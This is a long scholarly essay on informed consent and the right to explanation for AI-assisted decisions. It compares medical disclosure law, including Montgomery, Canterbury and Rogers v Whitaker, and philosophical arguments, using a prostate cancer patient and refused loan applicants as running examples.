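*AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (Pruski, 2024) considers a case in which care without AI is worse, whereas most of the debate assumes that AI is the risk to mention. In Britain, since *Montgomery*, the legal duty to disclose a risk also depends on what a reasonable patient would find significant. Pruski imagines an AI tool that lets staff without specialist training diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. If the body that evaluates treatments for the National Health Service found that emergency departments using the tool had better results at lower cost, it would be odd to insist on a warning about the AI, because the material risk would be that of human care alone.

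Pruski compares a patient who refuses the tool with one who rejects modern medicine and asks for bloodletting. The patient is free to refuse, but the hospital may have no other service to offer. Laboratories already analyse blood samples by machine, and doctors do not offer patients a manual alternative. It is reasonable to trust the result because the equipment and the staff are regulated.

The argument depends on good evidence that the AI improves care for patients like this one. Where that evidence exists, it changes what a doctor should say, but does not obviously justify leaving the AI unmentioned. If a patient has a real choice between care with AI and care without it, the doctor has to mention the AI to explain the risk of going without it. By the same argument, hospitals that have not adopted the better tool might have to tell patients about it, since Canterbury requires doctors to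 discuss alternatives. Cohen finds it odd to make a hospital list all the technology it has not bought. But he notes that if only hospitals using AI have to disclose, the law may discourage hospitals from adopting a tool that would help patients.

Pruski still thinks it prudent for now to tell patients when AI has a substantial part in their diagnosis or treatment. Many would not think to ask, and some object to AI for reasons unrelated to medical risk, such as a fear that it will take people's jobs. This advice would no longer apply once AI became routine.

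### The average person and the ideal one

Much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the standard. A "reasonable person" could be a typical person, whose wishes a survey could discover, or an ideal person, who cares about what a patient ought to care about. The judges in Canterbury did not separate the two. They wrote that a doctor can sense how "the average, reasonable patient" would react, as if average people were always reasonable.

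On the empirical reading, researchers could test whether the use of AI is material by describing a treatment to two groups, mentioning AI to only one, and comparing how many people in each accept. Cohen guesses that people would care a great deal when the decision is important and the AI's advice dominates. Surveys of what people want to be told point towards disclosure. Psychiatric News (2024) reports that Platt and colleagues found a stronger average desire for notification about AI than an earlier survey had found about the use of patients' health information or biological samples. They concluded that health systems should now be asking when and how to notify patients, not whether to. But wanting to be notified of a fact doesn't show that it is material, because someone may want to know it even if it wouldn't affect whether they accept the treatment.

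Averages also depend on whom researchers ask, and when. Cohen cites a 2017 report by the consultancy PwC on whether people would let a robot perform major surgery if studies showed that it did so better than a doctor. In Nigeria 69% were willing, against 27% in Britain. The question concerned robots that operate, not AI that advises, but the answers show how far the two readings can diverge. A British court that followed the average would treat the use of a robot as highly significant, while one that asked what a patient ought to care about might give more weight to the studies. Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI, at a pace that depends partly on whether doctors have to tell patients about it.

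The normative reading avoids these problems, but its supporters disagree about what the ideal patient would want. Cohen considers the usual justifications for informed consent, including autonomy and trust, and finds the reasons for disclosure strongest when a hospital or insurer restricts the doctor's freedom to depart from the AI, and when the doctor lacks good grounds for trusting it. Cohen also discusses a 1989 proposal by Howard Brody, under which doctors would reveal the basis for their choice of treatment by thinking aloud. This rule would require a doctor to mention almost any AI that influenced her. If thinking aloud means explaining how the AI reached its answer, a doctor who used an opaque system might never be able to comply. Cohen considers the rule more radical than it looks, because doctors do not now reveal their reliance on colleagues or journals.

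### Both readings applied to the two cases

The empirical reading supports telling the man with prostate cancer about the AI. His doctor based her recommendation on its analysis, and surgery could leave him incontinent, so this is the kind of case in which Cohen expects patients to care about the AI's role. Mello and her colleagues' factors also favour telling him, because the possible harm is serious and he could seek a second opinion or choose surveillance. A court would still have to decide whether knowing about the AI would have changed the choice.

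On Cohen's normative reading, the answer depends on facts about the system. If the doctor had good evidence that it advises men like him well, and was free to disagree with it, she could reasonably say nothing. But he may have reason to ask what the system was designed to achieve. Hatherley notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments that lengthen life over those that preserve its quality. If the prostate system did the same, a man worried about incontinence would have good reason to want to know. Hatherley would reply that it is enough for the doctor to understand the system's priorities and discuss the patient's own. That is a fair answer if she understands the system's priorities, but a doctor using a commercial product may not.

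The readings can swap conclusions if the AI recommended surveillance and the doctor overruled it. A typical patient who distrusts AI might be relieved, and surveys about doctors relying on AI offer little evidence of how patients feel about doctors ignoring it. An ideal patient would want to know how good the system is. If it has a better record than doctors in such cases, its disagreement is a reason to reconsider the surgery, and Pruski's argument suggests the doctor should mention the risk of relying on her judgment alone.

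For the loan applicant, the empirical reading depends on who counts as in her position. Suppose the lender asks 1,000 refused applicants which single fact they would most like to hear, and only 100 of them have a missed payment on file. Most of the other 900 might choose income, making it the most common answer. If the lender asked only the 100, the most common answer might be the missed payment. Cohen raises the same problem in medicine, asking whether the law should imagine a reasonable patient or a reasonable cancer patient. Canterbury supports using the narrower group, because it takes into account what the decider knows about the person's position, and the lender knows what is on her file.

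On the normative reading, the lender should mention the missed payment even if most people in the narrower group were more curious about income, because she would have scored 550 without it and she can tell whether the entry is true. The aspirin comparison does not help the lender. Good evidence that the formula predicts defaults would justify using it, but even a formula that is accurate across thousands of loans could have led to her refusal because of a mistake in her record.

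## The view that the particular person's needs set what must be explained

A real patient or applicant may care about things that an imaginary reasonable person would ignore. The particular-person standard requires the decider to address those concerns. Oklahoma's highest court adopted it in full in 1979. Australian and British courts later adopted a compromise that requires a doctor to disclose both what a reasonable patient would find significant and what the doctor knows or should know this particular patient would find significant.

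### Montgomery v Lanarkshire

Nadine Montgomery, who brought the claim in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, and they have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck in the pelvis after the head has come out. Doctors can resolve about 70% of cases by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders, but more drastic methods include cutting through a joint in her pelvis. When dystocia happens to a diabetic mother, the baby has about a 0.2% risk of nerve damage to an arm, and a below 0.1% risk of brain damage or death from a trapped umbilical cord.

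Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about delivering such a large baby. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small, and she believed that most women told about shoulder dystocia would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not think was in their interest. She said she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about specific risks. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and twelve minutes passed between the appearance of his head and his delivery. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented both injuries.

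The Scottish courts rejected the claim. They relied on medical opinion, focused on the small risk of grave injury, and held that expressing worry was not the same as asking about a specific risk. The Supreme Court reversed their decision, holding that McLellan should have disclosed the 9–10% risk of dystocia itself, which is dangerous and frightening for the mother even if the baby is unharmed, and should have discussed a caesarean.

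Under the court's test of materiality, a doctor must disclose any risk that would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position. The doctor must also disclose any risk that they know, or reasonably should know, would probably matter to this particular patient. The judges said that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because the answer also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefits, and what the alternatives are. Doctors do not satisfy the duty by bombarding a patient with technical detail or collecting a signature. As under *Canterbury*, they may withhold a risk to protect the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice they disagree with. They need not discuss risks with a patient who prefers not to know.

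### Rogers v Whitaker

The test came from the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. In 1984 a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, operated on that eye to improve its appearance and perhaps restore some sight. The operation triggered an inflammation that blinded her good eye. This complication follows about one in 14,000 such operations, although an old injury like hers makes it slightly more likely. Rogers said it had not occurred to him to mention the risk.

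Whitaker had questioned her surgeon, Rogers, "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before surgery she asked whether something could cover her good eye to protect it, and the hospital notes recorded her fear that he would operate on the wrong eye. But she never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors thought that only that specific question called for a warning. The judges found that view curious. Her anxiety had shown Rogers what mattered to her, and she was not required to know enough medicine to ask it. She kept her award of about 800,000 Australian dollars.

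The UK judges also said disclosure should not depend on questions, because patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it, and many feel intimidated by their doctor. A rule that gives more information to patients who ask specific questions therefore favors those who already have some.

### Oklahoma's fully individual standard

Norma Jo Scott had a hysterectomy for fibroid tumours and became incontinent because of a hole between her bladder and vagina, which took three more operations to repair. She said her surgeon had not told her about the risks or the alternatives. In *Scott v. Bradford* (1979), the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell a patient enough for that patient to make an intelligent choice. A risk is material if it would be likely to affect the patient's decision. This definition does not mention a reasonable person or require the doctor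 to have known of the patient's concern.

Five judges supported the rule and extended it to causation. The other four would have used the reasonable-person test from *Canterbury v. Spence*. Scott lost because the court found that the trial judge had instructed the jury adequately, and the new duty applied only to later cases.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court extended doctors' duty to inform patients in *Allen v. Harrison* (2016). Teresa Allen had swallowed a small nail, and an emergency doctor told her to eat fibre and let it pass. He did not mention that another doctor could remove it surgically or with an endoscope, a tube passed down the throat. The next day she needed emergency surgery for a perforated bowel. The judges held, by seven votes to two, that the duty covers non-invasive treatment and reasonable alternatives that the doctor does not recommend or cannot perform. An Oklahoma patient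 whose doctor used an AI to choose a preventive drug would therefore not lose a claim merely because the treatment did not involve surgery.

### Why the individual should come first

The best argument for the standard is that the choice belongs to the person who will live with the result, and that person's values may be unusual. Lady Hale, one of the *Montgomery* judges, thought that McLellan's opposition to caesareans looked like a belief that vaginal birth was morally preferable, not a purely medical judgment. Some women value a natural birth enough to accept its risks and others do not, and a doctor's training does not show which of them are right.

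The reasonable-person standard protects such people only when their wishes are common. As the Oklahoma judges pointed out, a patient loses the right to decide if they would have refused a treatment that a reasonable person would accept. Heywood and Miola's *The Changing Face of Pre-Operative Medical Disclosure* describes an English example, *FM v Ipswich Hospital NHS Trust* (2015). A mother had been through one traumatic birth, and nobody had told her that her second baby's shoulders had got stuck. The judge accepted that this information might not have changed most women's plans for a third birth, but found that it would have changed hers.

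The man with prostate cancer may be unusual too. If he told his doctor that he had come to her for a human being's judgment, she would know that the AI's role mattered to him, even if most patients would not care. *Montgomery* might still not help him, since its test covers risks and alternative treatments, and a court would have to extend it to how a doctor reached her advice. Oklahoma's broader concern with what a patient needs for an intelligent choice suits him better, but he would still lack an injury from an undisclosed risk.

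### Hindsight and time

A patient who has suffered a rare complication will naturally say that a warning would have mattered. The Oklahoma judges replied that careful doctors can protect themselves by informing every patient adequately, but this does little to help a doctor who cannot tell beforehand which fact a patient will later call decisive. The British and Australian test is easier to defend because it depends on what the doctor knew or should have known at the time, and there may be good evidence of that. Whitaker's fear, for example, was recorded in the hospital notes. In *Montgomery*, the trial judge suspected that hindsight had affected the mother's testimony, so the Supreme Court relied mainly on McLellan, who had said that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean.

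Tailored advice also takes time. *The conundrums of the reasonable patient standard in English medical law* (Kwok, Ip and Lee, 2023) describes an imaginary patient who calmly accepts the risks of having a lung removed but keeps asking about the mark a needle might leave on his arm. Other patients are waiting, and his doctor has to end the conversation at some point. The *Montgomery* judges anticipated the general objection about time. They answered that professional guidance already required such conversations, and that a legal duty was needed to make hurried or reluctant doctors hold them. They also thought that patients who understood the risks might be less inclined to sue. These answers don't give doctors more time, but the duty is only to take reasonable care, so a court could excuse a doctor who eventually stops discussing the needle mark.

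The judges admitted that their test would make lawsuits less predictable, and considered this acceptable. Later cases bear this out. According to the Cambridge University Law Society's *Materiality after Montgomery*, English judges have treated a 1 in 50,000 risk of a blood clot in the lung as material, but not a 1 in 1,000 risk of cerebral palsy. The article points to the seriousness of a lung clot, which can be fatal, but cerebral palsy is serious too, so seriousness hardly explains the difference.

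### What the doctor can know

Another of Kwok and colleagues' imaginary patients is a divorced man in his seventies who needs a hernia operation that carries a risk of infertility below 0.01%. He has a new partner aged 35 and very much wants children, but is too embarrassed to say so. The surgeon does not mention infertility, and the man becomes infertile. Kwok and colleagues fear that the surgeon would be liable, because a reasonable person who shared this man's wish would want to know about the risk.

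That depends on what belongs to a patient's "position". Heywood and Miola think that courts mainly count physical facts, such as having only one good eye, and leave beliefs and eccentricities to the part of the test about the particular patient. On their reading, the surgeon would be safe unless she knew or should have known about the wish. The danger is greater under Oklahoma's rule, which has no such limit. Even there, the surgeon could avoid the problem by mentioning infertility in one sentence to every man who has the operation.

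The British Orthopaedic Association (2018) notes that the particular-patient part of the test could be called "doubly subjective", since it relies on what a doctor thinks a patient thinks is important. But a doctor can't escape liability simply by paying no attention, because the test also covers what the doctor "should reasonably be aware" of.

It is less clear how much this part of the test adds. The Australian judges said that a reasonable person with one good eye might well have wanted Whitaker's warning, and Lady Hale thought that any reasonable mother would want to consider the risks Montgomery faced, so neither woman needed unusual values to win. Heywood and Miola also find it hard to see how a doctor could be liable for ignoring a concern that the patient never raised, unless it was in the notes or somewhere else the doctor should have looked.

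An uncommon concern affects what a doctor must disclose if the patient reveals it. Under the *Bolam* test, medical opinion alone decides what to disclose, so a patient's question would logically change nothing. If only a reasonable person's wishes counted, a doctor could dismiss the question as eccentric. The Cambridge article cites *Thefaut v Johnston* (2017), in which a judge took into account that a patient was particularly cautious. Considering individual concerns helps patients like her, but it does little for those who say nothing.

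### Three applicants with the same file

Suppose three people apply to the lender, each with an income of 40,000, three years in the job and one missed payment on file. All three score 510, and the lender refuses them. Ana never missed a payment, and the entry is a mistake. Ben did miss one, but next month a promotion will raise his income to 54,000. Carla also missed one, and expects no raise or other change for years. The lender can make the same three true statements to each of them.

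| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the missed payment, you would have scored 550 | She can contest the refusal now | He cannot undo it | She cannot undo it |
| With an income of 53,334, you would have passed | She might chase a raise she does not need | He can apply again next month | She cannot reach it |
| With seven years in the job, you would have scored 550 | She might wait four years for nothing | His raise will come sooner | She has at least four years to wait |

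Ana needs the statement about the missed payment. Once the lender removes the entry, she scores 550 and gets the loan. Ben needs the income figure, not just the word "income", because he would score 552 at 54,000 but only 540 at 50,000, and would fail again. If he got a raise to only 50,000, none of the three statements would be the best one for him. It would be more useful to tell him that one more year in the job would then be enough.

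The statements are least useful to Carla. They might save her from paying for another hopeless application, or lead her to try a different lender. But she would probably learn more from a fact they leave out, such as how long the system counts a missed payment against her.

The files are identical, so a lender that considered only a reasonable person in the applicant's position would send all three applicants the same letter. The files also don't show the applicants' particular needs. The lender can solve this by sending all three statements when there are only three inputs, but with hundreds it would have to choose which statements to send, and to choose well it would have to ask the applicants what they need.

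The lender has to show Ana the missed payment on her file before inviting her to ask questions, because she does not know it is there. She is in the same position as a patient who cannot ask about a risk she has never heard of.

### Software that asks

Software can collect some of this information from the person. *GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a website that looks for the easiest set of changes that would turn an applicant's refusal into an approval. It works with models that, like the loan formula, give points for each input (and sometimes for pairs of inputs) and add them up. The applicant can mark a change as easy, hard or impossible, set limits on it, and cap the number of changes. The tool then produces new plans that fit these choices.

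Wang and colleagues recruited 50 American crowdworkers and analysed the results of the 41 who passed a short quiz. Participants pretended to be refused loan applicants and used the tool until they found at least one plan they liked. Thirty-three chose plans that reflected their own preferences, while eight chose from the plans that the tool offered at the start. Participants took about eight and a half minutes on average. Their preferences differed widely, and they treated the loan amount as very easy to change in six of the chosen plans and as impossible to change in nine.

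The study is good evidence that one standard plan will not suit everybody. It is weaker evidence that personalising the plans made them better, because it had no control group and people who adjusted their preferences also saw more plans. None of the participants needed an actual loan. Seven of them also reported strange advice, such as a plan that recommended borrowing 13 dollars more. Personalising an explanation can reveal this kind of problem in a model, but it does not make the model's advice sensible.

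*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that tries to reduce the work for the applicant. It shows the person a few possible plans, asks which one they prefer, and uses the answer to estimate how difficult they find each kind of change. Suppose each extra thousand of income takes an applicant 1 unit of effort and each extra year in the job takes 10. Reaching 550 through income alone would take about 13.3 units, while reaching it through time in the job would take 40. A lender that wrongly put a year at 2 units would rate the job plan at only 8 and recommend it. The applicant would then spend about 26.7 units more than necessary, and the paper's term for this excess is regret. In tests with simulated preferences, asking a handful of questions led to plans that took up to 50% less effort than those from methods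 that ignored the individual.

A language model could hold a similar conversation in ordinary words. It could ask Ben whether he expects a raise, or ask the hernia patient whether he hopes to have children. Longer conversations would cost the decider very little, which largely answers the cost objection for a lender. They may also increase what the law requires, because the easier it is to ask about someone's concerns, the harder it is to argue that the decider could not reasonably have known about them.

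In medicine, having a chatbot explain decisions to patients would save doctors only some of the time that explaining takes. If a patient confides in the chatbot, the transcript resembles any other note on the file, and a doctor who never reads it might be liable for missing what it contains. The doctor would need time to read it and discuss the answers. The conversation also takes the patient's time, and even a fluent one is useful only if what the software says about the decision is true.

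### Personal data and persuasion

Tailoring requires information that the decider would not otherwise have. De Toni and colleagues describe a person whom an algorithm advises to cut monthly spending that is high because of medical bills for a recent illness. The lender cannot work this out from the financial profile. To get better advice, the applicant would have to reveal the illness to a company that has just refused a loan and might use the information against the next application. Carla would be giving up her privacy for a tailored plan that offers her little benefit.

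A decider that knows what someone cares about can also use this knowledge to persuade. McLellan had a good idea what her patients would choose if they knew about shoulder dystocia, which was why she did not tell them. A lender's software could do something similar without making a false statement. If it learned that Ana was ambitious and disliked disputes, it could tell her about the income she needs and leave out the missed payment. She might be satisfied with an explanation that fitted her and never find out that the lender had made a mistake.

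This could happen even if nobody intended it. A tool designed for recourse will favour whatever people say they can change. If the software asks Ana how easily she could change her number of missed payments, she might reasonably answer that nobody can change the past, and the software would then drop the one fact she needs. GAM Coach reduces this danger by letting users look through all the inputs, but a conversation that moves straight to advice might not. The lender could therefore send every refused applicant the recorded inputs before the software asks any questions, and let applicants correct them without disclosing their plans, health or preferences.

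## The view that individual explanation is not what is owed

The three standards differ on who selects the information, but they all require that each affected person receive some. Several philosophers reject that requirement for decisions made by AI. Some would have the decider prove that the system is accurate, and others would rely on independent testing or monitor the system's effects on society as a whole. Their opponents defend a right to explanation, though often not a purely individual one.

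### Accuracy in place of explanation

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) criticises a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex London. London argues that doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and that a less accurate system harms patients by missing diseases or sending people for needless tests. Doctors also use many treatments without a theory of why they work, which was the point of Cohen's comparison with aspirin. London concludes that where the underlying causes are not understood, nobody should prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one.

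Suppose 100 men in a group have a dangerous prostate tumour. An opaque system finds 95 of the tumours and an explainable one finds 90. A hospital that insists on the explainable system misses five more, and explanations would be of little help to those five men. But this argument depends on the difference in accuracy. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and if both systems find 95 tumours, London's reasoning is no objection to choosing the explainable one.

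Supporters of this view consider more than test scores. Durán and Jongsma, who think reliability can justify trusting an opaque medical system, also consider how developers built and maintained it and whether its outputs make sense to experts. A system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail on the last point even if it scored well, because experts do not accept facial structure as a sign of criminality. Krishnan adds that an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing a system's results across groups, without knowing how it reached them.

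Buijsman argues that even if only results mattered, a system's accuracy would not be enough. People sometimes follow a system's bad advice and ignore its good advice, so the accuracy of their decisions can differ from the system's. Good results over time also depend on correcting mistakes, and people need to know the reasoning behind a decision to dispute it.

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, suggests why London's argument is so persuasive in medicine. Researchers can measure a medical system's results in trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Lending differs on all three points. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Applicants have less reason to trust the lender, and their interests differ from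 its own. Even an excellent overall record would not help Ana, the applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment.

### The charge of a double standard

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason, roughly the idea that citizens should be able to accept the grounds on which others exercise power over them. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what its supporters want. They also accuse supporters of demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

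*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) begins with why people want explanations. Someone whose mortgage application fails might learn that it failed because her loan history was short. That may be enough if she only wants to do better next time. If she wants to judge whether the rule is fair, she also has to know why loan history counts. A long history might be evidence that a person uses credit responsibly, or it might just be more common among the rich, which would make the rule harder to defend.

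Taylor doubts that automated systems can reliably provide either kind of answer. It may be impossible to identify what made the difference in a complex model, and Taylor thinks a machine has no reasons to give. Even if engineers solved these problems, a right to explanation would require far more scrutiny of organisations than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. Taylor does not consider this objection decisive, but thinks the case for the right has to be strong enough to justify such an upheaval.

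The comparison with a cloud leaves out the people who designed the system. Someone at the lender decided to count missed payments and to subtract 40 points for each, and the applicant can reasonably ask why. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons but notes that companies usually keep these secret. A law could require companies to disclose them. The objection is more convincing for a machine-learning model, because the lender chose its data and its goal but nobody chose how much weight each input would get.

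Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes instead. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, British authorities replaced many school exams with calculated grades. The calculation took into account each school's expected performance, so pupils at underperforming schools got lower grades. Anyone comparing the results could see this pattern without understanding the calculation. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well judging systems by their outcomes would protect individual autonomy. A pupil could learn from the pattern that the system was unfair to schools like hers, but not whether her own grade was wrong.

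### Whether people meet the standard

People are easier to question than machines, because an applicant can ask a loan officer what worried him, tell him something he didn't know and perhaps change his mind. But the officer may have invented his explanation after the decision, even if he believes it. If people cannot reliably explain their own decisions, it seems unfair to demand that machines do so.

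In one respect, though, it is easier to find out how a machine reached its answer than how a person did. Anyone with access to the loan formula can remove the missed payment, run the formula again and get 550, but nobody can return the loan officer to the state he was in that afternoon and change a single fact.

Lazar replies that holding an institution to account does not require reading anyone's mind. An official can show which procedure he followed, what evidence he had, whether he treated similar cases alike and whether he had the authority to decide. An organisation that uses an algorithm can provide the same information. Buijsman adds that other people can assess the reasons someone gives even if those reasons are imperfect. If a loan officer disliked Ana and blamed the missed payment to hide his dislike, he would still have given her a reason she could disprove.

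The charge is fair against anyone who wants explanations only from machines, or who demands a complete account of a model's workings but would accept a one-sentence explanation from a bank manager. It fails against a duty that applies to both people and machines, such as the American rule that lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) also defends a right against any powerful institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses computers. It opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what crime he is accused of.

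### Whether people can use an explanation

Grote and Paulo (2025) object that an explanation may be useless to the person who gets it. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument, interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and we cannot presume that lay people have both. Grote and Paulo call their position a minimalist account of the right to explanation, and would move towards a "medical model", in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather confront the trade-offs directly.

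This is a good objection to sending someone a chart of how much each of 200 inputs contributed to her score, but it is much less convincing against telling her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. Huang and Grote cite research indicating that children learn to reason this way about past events between the ages of five and twelve.

Independent testing protects people who would never read an explanation. But Huang and Grote object that it takes away the individual's agency. The loan applicant could do nothing about her own refusal.

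### Consideration as the basic duty

Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) argue in *What We Owe to Decision Subjects* that the debate should start with what a decider owes the person, not with transparency. They think the decider owes her two kinds of consideration, evidential and moral, and that how transparent a system has to be depends on what due consideration requires in the circumstances. In the loan case, evidential consideration might mean relying on accurate and relevant information about the applicant, and moral consideration might mean giving proper weight to what a refusal would do to her.

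*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that automated decisions sometimes violate duties of consideration, and that these violations are a weighty reason against using opaque systems. This approach is therefore not a general defence of such systems.

This view explains how a lender can wrong someone who never asks for an explanation. If the lender refuses Ana because of an entry it made no effort to check, it has already failed her, and a clear letter afterwards does not undo that. But she cannot tell whether the lender considered her case properly. Someone has to check, and Ana may be the only person who knows the entry is false.

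### Vredenburgh on knowing the rules

Vredenburgh understands a right as a limit on what deciders may do. To justify one, we have to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect the interest as well, and that the burden is tolerable. The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having some say in the rules, planning one's life around them and objecting when someone applies them wrongly. Complicated rules and opaque algorithms threaten this interest, which matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which others hold power over them.

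Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the possible objection that people only need evidence that something went wrong. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer, and they might see nothing suspicious in a red score. To judge whether the employers treated them fairly, they would need to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

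Vredenburgh argues against requiring individual explanations because tailoring them to each person would be too expensive. Deciders would have to provide only a high-level description of the rules, the reasons for them, and what people generally have to do to satisfy them. Experts, similar to caseworkers in a welfare office, would help people apply this information to their own situation free of charge.

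People can sometimes correct a system's mistakes if they know only its general rules. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments took a person's yearly income, spread it evenly over the year and sent a debt notice if the result was too high for the benefits received. A seasonal worker might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The system would treat her as earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and might demand her benefits back. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

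This works because the seasonal worker knows what she earned and when, but Ana does not know what is in her file. If the lender published the entire loan formula, she could calculate that she should have scored 550 and realise that something was wrong. She would learn nothing useful from a high-level statement that missed payments lower the score, because she believes she has missed none. A free expert could look at her file, but she would need a reason to consult one. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations of loan decisions in societies where poorer people depend on credit for their education, and Ana would need an explanation of that kind.

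Critics also object that explanation can reduce accuracy. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that when nobody can fix the criteria for a decision in advance and deciders have to discover them, requiring full explanations that are both true and independently checkable would make the decisions less accurate, whether people or AI systems made them. Self-advocacy therefore cannot support a general right by itself, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in some cases. The objection is a serious problem for a right that covers every kind of judgment, but it hardly affects the loan formula, whose criteria are already fixed.

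Munch and Bjerring (2025) ask in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* whether language models could make explanations cheaper. Vredenburgh would already accept AI advisers for some decisions that distribute benefits, and would reserve human experts for people dealing with an appeal.

### Lazar on legitimate power

Lazar defends explanation as a condition for exercising power over other people. AI gives a few people influence over many lives. For example, courts in several American jurisdictions have used COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending, to inform pretrial detention decisions. If the head of the company that owns COMPAS told its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect decisions in dozens of places.

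The argument is that, except when something extremely important is at stake, power is permissible only if those who hold it have the right to hold it and follow proper procedures. That right comes from the community's authorisation. But a community cannot meaningfully authorise or restrain people whose use of power it cannot examine, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

Lazar illustrates the need for openness with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer selects them at random and notifies only them, and the town keeps no record. When one of them tells a resident to pick up some litter, the resident cannot distinguish the constable from a bossy stranger. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

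Lazar thinks deciders owe explanations mainly to the political community, and to the affected person as one of its members. They need not explain every decision, as long as they can when asked, and it may be enough to explain the system as a whole. If publishing the rules would help people game them, representatives of the public can examine the system on everyone's behalf.

This is a good reply to the view that only results matter, since a wise and kind dictator may also get good results. It is harder to apply to a private lender. Lazar distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, from companies the public merely permits to operate. Companies of the second kind must still show that they have permission, but the full procedural requirements may not apply to them. Even if the lender explained its formula to a parliamentary committee,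 the committee would have no particular reason to look at Ana's file.

### Reasons for the particular decision

According to Huang and Grote, *The right to justification* (Dishaw 2025) argues that informed self-advocacy is not enough to establish a right to explanation, and that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that individual decision. Huang and Grote themselves use "justification" for the question of whether an organisation should use the system at all.

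Ana's case supports Dishaw on this point. The lender could have excellent reasons for its formula and still have no good reason to refuse her. But Taylor's doubts apply here too. If nobody can follow the model that made a decision, the decider may be unable to give the reasons for it. The decider would then have to stop using the model for such decisions or give it a smaller role.

Buijsman recommends a smaller role for AI. In one of his examples, an insurer's system automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to an employee, who evaluates them without the AI's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the person who rejected it. In another example, a system suggests which tests to run for suspected sepsis but does not diagnose it. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can explain it by pointing to the test results.

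### What the patient and the applicant would get

The table extends each argument to the man with prostate cancer and the loan applicant.

| View | The patient | The loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| London | Evidence from trials that the system advises well | Evidence that the formula predicts defaults, if the argument extends to lending |
| Grote and Paulo | Assurance from an independent body that the system is safe | The same assurance about the formula |
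| Taylor | Monitoring of how patients fare | Monitoring of whether the formula favours the rich |
| Grant and colleagues | Advice based on good evidence about him and proper regard for his interests | A decision based on accurate evidence and proper regard for her interests |
| Vredenburgh | The general grounds for recommending surgery, and help in understanding them | The lender's rules, the reasons for them and a free adviser |
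| Lazar | A system that the hospital can explain to the public | A formula that the lender can explain to the public or its representatives |
| Dishaw | The reasons for recommending surgery to him | The reasons for refusing her, including the missed payment |
| Buijsman | A doctor who can justify the advice without referring to the AI | A human reviewer who decides without seeing her score |

Proof of testing is worth more to the patient than to the applicant, because he and his doctor both want the treatment to go well. The tests still have to cover the results he cares about, such as incontinence, not only survival. He can also ask his doctor to explain her advice, while an applicant refused automatically may have nobody to ask.

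A human reviewer would help the applicant only by questioning the record. An employee who saw a missed payment on Ana's file might refuse her for the same reason as the formula, though he could at least tell her the reason.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people, and 100 of them have a false missed payment on file. An inspector who checked a random 500 of these files against the original payment records would find about five of the mistakes. The lender would learn roughly how common the problem was and might improve its records, but about 95 people would still not know why it had refused them. If it listed the recorded missed payments in every refusal letter, all 100 would have a chance to object. Because such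 mistakes are rare, the lender has a good reason not to write 10,000 detailed explanations, but adding one line to each letter would cost very little.

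## Disclosure before a choice and explanation after a decision

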